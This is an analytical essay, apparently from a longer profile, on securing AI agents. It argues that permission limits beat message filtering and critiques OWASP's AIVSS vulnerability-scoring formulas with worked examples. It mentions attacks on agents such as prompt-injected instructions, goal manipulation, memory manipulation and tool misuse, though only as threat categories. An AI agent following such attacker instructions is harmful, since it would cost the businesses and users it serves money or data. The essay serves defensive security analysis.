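An attacker can usually try again. If a filter catches 98% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Real attempts aren't independent, but attackers can learn from their failures, which may make the odds worse for the defender.

For this reason, restricting an agent's permissions probably matters more than filtering its messages. A support agent that can refund at most $50 per order can't lose $5,000 on one order, whether it misunderstood the customer or obeyed an attacker. The limit works even if nobody recognizes the attack. But the payment system has to enforce it, because an attacker might override an instruction to the model.

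Security researchers made this argument about voice assistants years earlier. One told eWeek, in *How Voice-Activated Assistants Pose Security Threats in Home, Office*, that voice control didn't suit every device and action, and that letting it do everything an office PC can do was "not a very smart architecture decision".

Limits have drawbacks too. An agent that needs approval for every payment saves less work, and an agent that can read private records and send email can leak those records without exceeding its permissions. A company could avoid giving one agent both abilities, or require approval only for large payments and deletions. Filters would then help by reducing the number of attacks that reach the agent.

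Giguere knows these principles well from cloud security. He mentions least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access it needs, and separation of duties, which divides a sensitive task so that no one party controls all of it. But he gives them only one sentence and leaves the discussion for a later blog post. In May 2026, his author page at Lakera still listed only the August essay.

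## Scoring vulnerabilities in AI agents

Giguere wrote at least one more article for Lakera, *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS*, in which he argues that security teams need a new way to score flaws in AI agents. His author page didn't list it, and Lakera published it without a visible byline or date, but an outside index of company blogs names him as the author.

He probably wrote it in the second half of 2025, since it explains a formula from version 0.5 of OWASP's *AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* (2025), a draft dated July 30, 2025. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, replaced that formula in March 2026.

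### Severity and risk

AIVSS builds on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. An analyst answers questions about the flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network, what access the attacker needs first, and how much damage would follow. The calculator for version 4.0 then sorts each combination of answers into a group of similar severity, as OWASP explains. It starts with the score experts gave that group and subtracts a little if the flaw is milder than the worst in the group. Scores of 9.0 and above are critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, and below 4.0 low.

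Giguere complains that teams treat severity as if it were risk. They panic about a flaw scored 9.8 and put off one scored 5.0, while attackers go for whatever is easiest and most profitable. If criminals are already using the 5.0 flaw to steal passwords and nobody has worked out how to exploit the 9.8, a team that fixes flaws in order of severity will start with the wrong one.

He recommends supplementing CVSS with two other sources. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, using data such as past attacks and whether exploit code is available. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, records flaws that attackers have already used. Either could move the 5.0 up the team's list. Giguere adds that CVSS deals poorly with attacks that chain several flaws, that analysts score inconsistently, and that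 scores often arrive late.

Some of this criticism is about how people use CVSS. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* calls CVSS a guide to severity and separates its built-in problems from the ways organizations use it. CVSS 4.0 has optional measures that adjust a score for known attacks and for a company's own systems. Giguere mentions only the one for known attacks.

His case is stronger for AI agents. Westcott (2026) points out in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks* that EPSS and the government list give every company the same result. But the danger of a flaw in an agent depends on what each company lets the agent do.

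### The averaging formula

AIVSS therefore gives the agent a score of its own. In version 0.5 this covers ten characteristics: autonomy, tool use, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents, unpredictability, self-modification, planning, awareness of context, and opacity. Each gets 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if it is limited, and 1 if it is fully present. Giguere gives the formula as:

AIVSS = ((CVSS base + agentic risk score) / 2) × threat multiplier

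With the multiplier at 1, a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0 in an agent that scores 8 gets (5 + 8) / 2 = 6.5, which seems reasonable. But a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.0 in an agent that scores 2 gets (9 + 2) / 2 = 5.5. It drops from critical to medium, although nothing about the agent makes the flaw less dangerous.

Giguere says the agentic score measures "how much worse" a flaw gets once an agent acts on its own. Averaging the agent's score with the flaw's can't measure that, because the result is lower than the flaw's score whenever the agent's score is. Ordinary software with none of the ten characteristics would have an agentic score of 0, so the formula would halve the rating of every flaw in it.

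OWASP defended the average as simple and transparent, and said it gave the flaw and the agent equal weight. In one of its own examples, a state-backed attacker slips malicious code into an open-source library for building agents and takes over every machine that runs it. The CVSS score is 9.3, but the agent's abilities have little to do with the attack, so OWASP gave the agent 1.0, and the final score was 5.0. OWASP said this "correctly moderates" the CVSS score, though a company that had lost control of its machines would probably consider 5.0 too low. In 2023 Giguere had wanted new software projects to begin by securing their delivery pipelines because of attacks like this, but the formula he now recommended ranked this one eighth out of ten.

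The score does rise when attacks are under way, as he also says, but only to what it would be without the multiplier, which can't exceed 1. Version 0.5 sets the multiplier at 1 for a flaw that attackers are exploiting and at 0.97 by default, with 0.91 suggested if no exploit is known. The 6.5 above would be 6.3 by default and 6.5 once attacks began. OWASP used 0.97 in all ten of its examples, and only one final score was higher than the CVSS score.

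### Version 0.8

OWASP received more than 1,000 public comments on version 0.5 and changed the formula. Ken Huang, one of the project's leaders, announced version 0.8 on March 19, 2026, in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It was still the current version in July, according to Westcott. The calculation now has two steps:

Agentic uplift = (10 − CVSS base) × (sum of the ten factors / 10) × threat multiplier

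AIVSS = (CVSS base + agentic uplift) × mitigation factor

The CVSS score is now the starting point, and the agent's characteristics fill part of the gap between it and 10. With both multipliers at 1, the two earlier examples work out as follows:

- The 5.0 flaw leaves a gap of 5. An agent that scores 8 fills 80% of it, which adds 4 and gives 9.0.
- The 9.0 flaw leaves a gap of 1. An agent that scores 2 fills 20% of it, which adds 0.2 and gives 9.2.

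Being in an agent can no longer lower a flaw's score below its CVSS base. Only the mitigation factor can do that, and its value depends on the actual protection in place. The factor is 1 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong. Strong protection would cut the score of 9.2 to 6.2. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and says the designers agreed on it among themselves, so it may change once companies report how well their protections work.

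The threat multiplier still has a maximum of 1, but it now falls to 0.5 if no exploit is known. In that case, the first example would score 7.0 instead of 9.0.

OWASP rescored its ten examples, this time with a default multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation:

| Risk | CVSS base | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
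| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Exploitation of agent networks | 8.3, later 9.4 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 5.7 | 8.9 |
| Unsafe control of critical systems | 6.9 | 5.8 | 9.2 |
| Supply chain attack | 9.3 | 5.0 | 9.7 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 3.0 | 7.1 |

The new formula rates seven of the ten scenarios critical and the other three high, while the old one rated none critical. That brings back a version of Giguere's complaint about CVSS, since a team that panics about a 9.8 now has seven critical scores to deal with. These scenarios are severe and assume no protection, so a real company's scores would probably vary more. Still, the equation pushes scores strongly toward the top of the scale. If an unprotected agent gets full marks on all ten characteristics, even a trivial flaw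 scores 10.0 when attackers are exploiting it.

OWASP also changed the agents' ratings. It raised the rating in the supply chain example from 1.0 to 6.5, although the attack is essentially the same. In the goal manipulation example, where an attacker gradually steers an assistant away from its purpose, it raised the rating from 4.0 to 6.5. With the old rating, the new equation would give that example 5.2 (medium) instead of 7.1 (high). OWASP had replaced planning with reliance on natural language as one of the ten characteristics, but this didn't change either total.

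Giguere had criticized CVSS because its scores depend on who does the scoring, and AIVSS adds ten more judgments. However, version 0.8 defines each level more precisely. For example, an agent gets 0.5 for memory that lasts one session and 1 for memory that carries over to the next.

The method can also count the same danger twice. In the tool misuse example, the CVSS score is already high partly because the agent connects to internal development systems, so an attack could spread to them. The agent then gets the maximum score for its access to those systems and for its links to the other agents there. The effect is small in this case only because a score of 9.4 leaves little room to rise.

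### Arithmetic on ranked ratings

OWASP warns in version 0.8 that a rise in score from 5.0 to 6.0 may not represent the same increase in harm as a rise from 9.0 to 10.0. It therefore tells users not to average the scores of different flaws, and to treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equal because both are critical.

This is sensible advice, but the equation itself adds and multiplies ratings of the same kind. It assumes, though nobody has shown, that memory lasting across sessions is twice as dangerous as memory lasting one session, and exactly as dangerous as an agent's ability to rewrite its own code.

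The problem remains with severity bands, because a small difference in score can move a flaw into another band. The 5.0 flaw in the agent that scores 8 gets 9.0 (critical) if attackers are exploiting it, but 8.9 (high) at the default multiplier. Yet OWASP says that for agents there is almost no practical difference between a demonstrated exploit and an active attack.

In December 2025, OWASP also asked contributors to rank the ten risks. They put access control violation first, closely followed by unsafe control of critical systems and goal manipulation. The equation gives goal manipulation the lowest score, even though OWASP presents the experts' rankings as support for its approach. This doesn't prove the equation wrong, because the average rankings were fairly close together and the example describes a mild case of goal manipulation.

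The project is developing a second method that uses decision trees to sort flaws by what a company should do about them. A related tool, *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, already sorts risks into priority levels, the top three of which users are meant to deal with first. It accepts a mix of scores from different CVSS versions, whereas AIVSS 0.8 accepts only CVSS 4.0.

### Is it practical?

Westcott, head of threat research at the security company Spektion, calls AIVSS promising but thinks most organizations can't use it yet. Scoring an agent takes expertise in AI security and detailed knowledge of how the agent works. An agent's developers may have both, but the companies that buy it and decide what it can access often don't.

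Agents also change quickly. Westcott counted 555 stable releases of OpenAI's coding agent Codex between January 1 and mid-July 2026, compared with 115 for the Chrome browser. If 3% of the Codex releases changed its risks, a company would have had to rescore each flaw at least 15 times in about six months. The 3% is hypothetical, but frequent changes do make scores harder to keep current. Reachability has a similar weakness.

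Westcott's claim that AIVSS needs a published CVE, an entry in the public catalog of software flaws, seems too strong. The equation needs a CVSS score, which anyone can work out with a free calculator. OWASP cites no CVE for one of its examples, an agent that fails to keep proper logs.

Neither Giguere nor OWASP appears to have replied. Version 0.8, released four months before the criticism, calls for a new assessment after material changes such as new tools, models or memory stores. Most routine updates wouldn't qualify, but someone would still have to notice the ones that do. Spektion sells software that monitors how programs behave while they run, so Westcott also has a commercial reason to prefer monitoring to scores.

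### Giguere's part in AIVSS

Giguere had a small, loosely documented part in the project. OWASP names four lead authors for version 0.5: Huang, Michael Bargury, Vineeth Sai Narajala and Bhavya Gupta. A longer list of key contributors and reviewers includes Giguere and his Lakera colleagues David Haber and Sam Watts. Haber, unlike Giguere, was also a founding member of the project. Huang writes in *Decoding the Future of AI Security* that more than 100 experts were involved. Version 0.8 lists Giguere again but doesn't specify whether he drafted text, reviewed it or helped in some other way.

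In his article, Giguere credits Lakera with helping to shape three of the ten risk categories: tool misuse, in which an agent uses a tool in a harmful or unintended way; cascading failures, in which one mistake spreads through connected systems; and untraceability, in which nobody can reconstruct what an agent did. He says Lakera has seen such problems while testing and protecting AI systems, but he describes no cases. There is no sign that he designed either equation.

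The idea behind AIVSS is close to an argument Giguere had been making since 2023, that a team can't judge a flaw without knowing what surrounds it. Version 0.8 illustrates this with SQL injection, the flaw he had used to explain reachability. OWASP compares a reporting tool that has this flaw with an agent that has the same flaw and can also read the database and email its contents to a competitor.

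Reachability is whether an attacker can get to the flaw, while the agentic score mostly concerns what could happen afterwards. The agentic score is closer to the example in Giguere's book of a flawed virtual machine with permission to read sensitive data. But a team has to estimate how opaque or unpredictable an agent is, whereas it can look up a machine's permissions.

The scores are most useful when they help a team decide what to restrict. If most of a score comes from the agent, OWASP advises limiting the agent's tools, memory or freedom to act, because fixing the flaw alone won't help much. In the goal manipulation example, wiping the assistant's memory after each session would halve its memory rating and lower the score from 7.1 (high) to 6.7 (medium).
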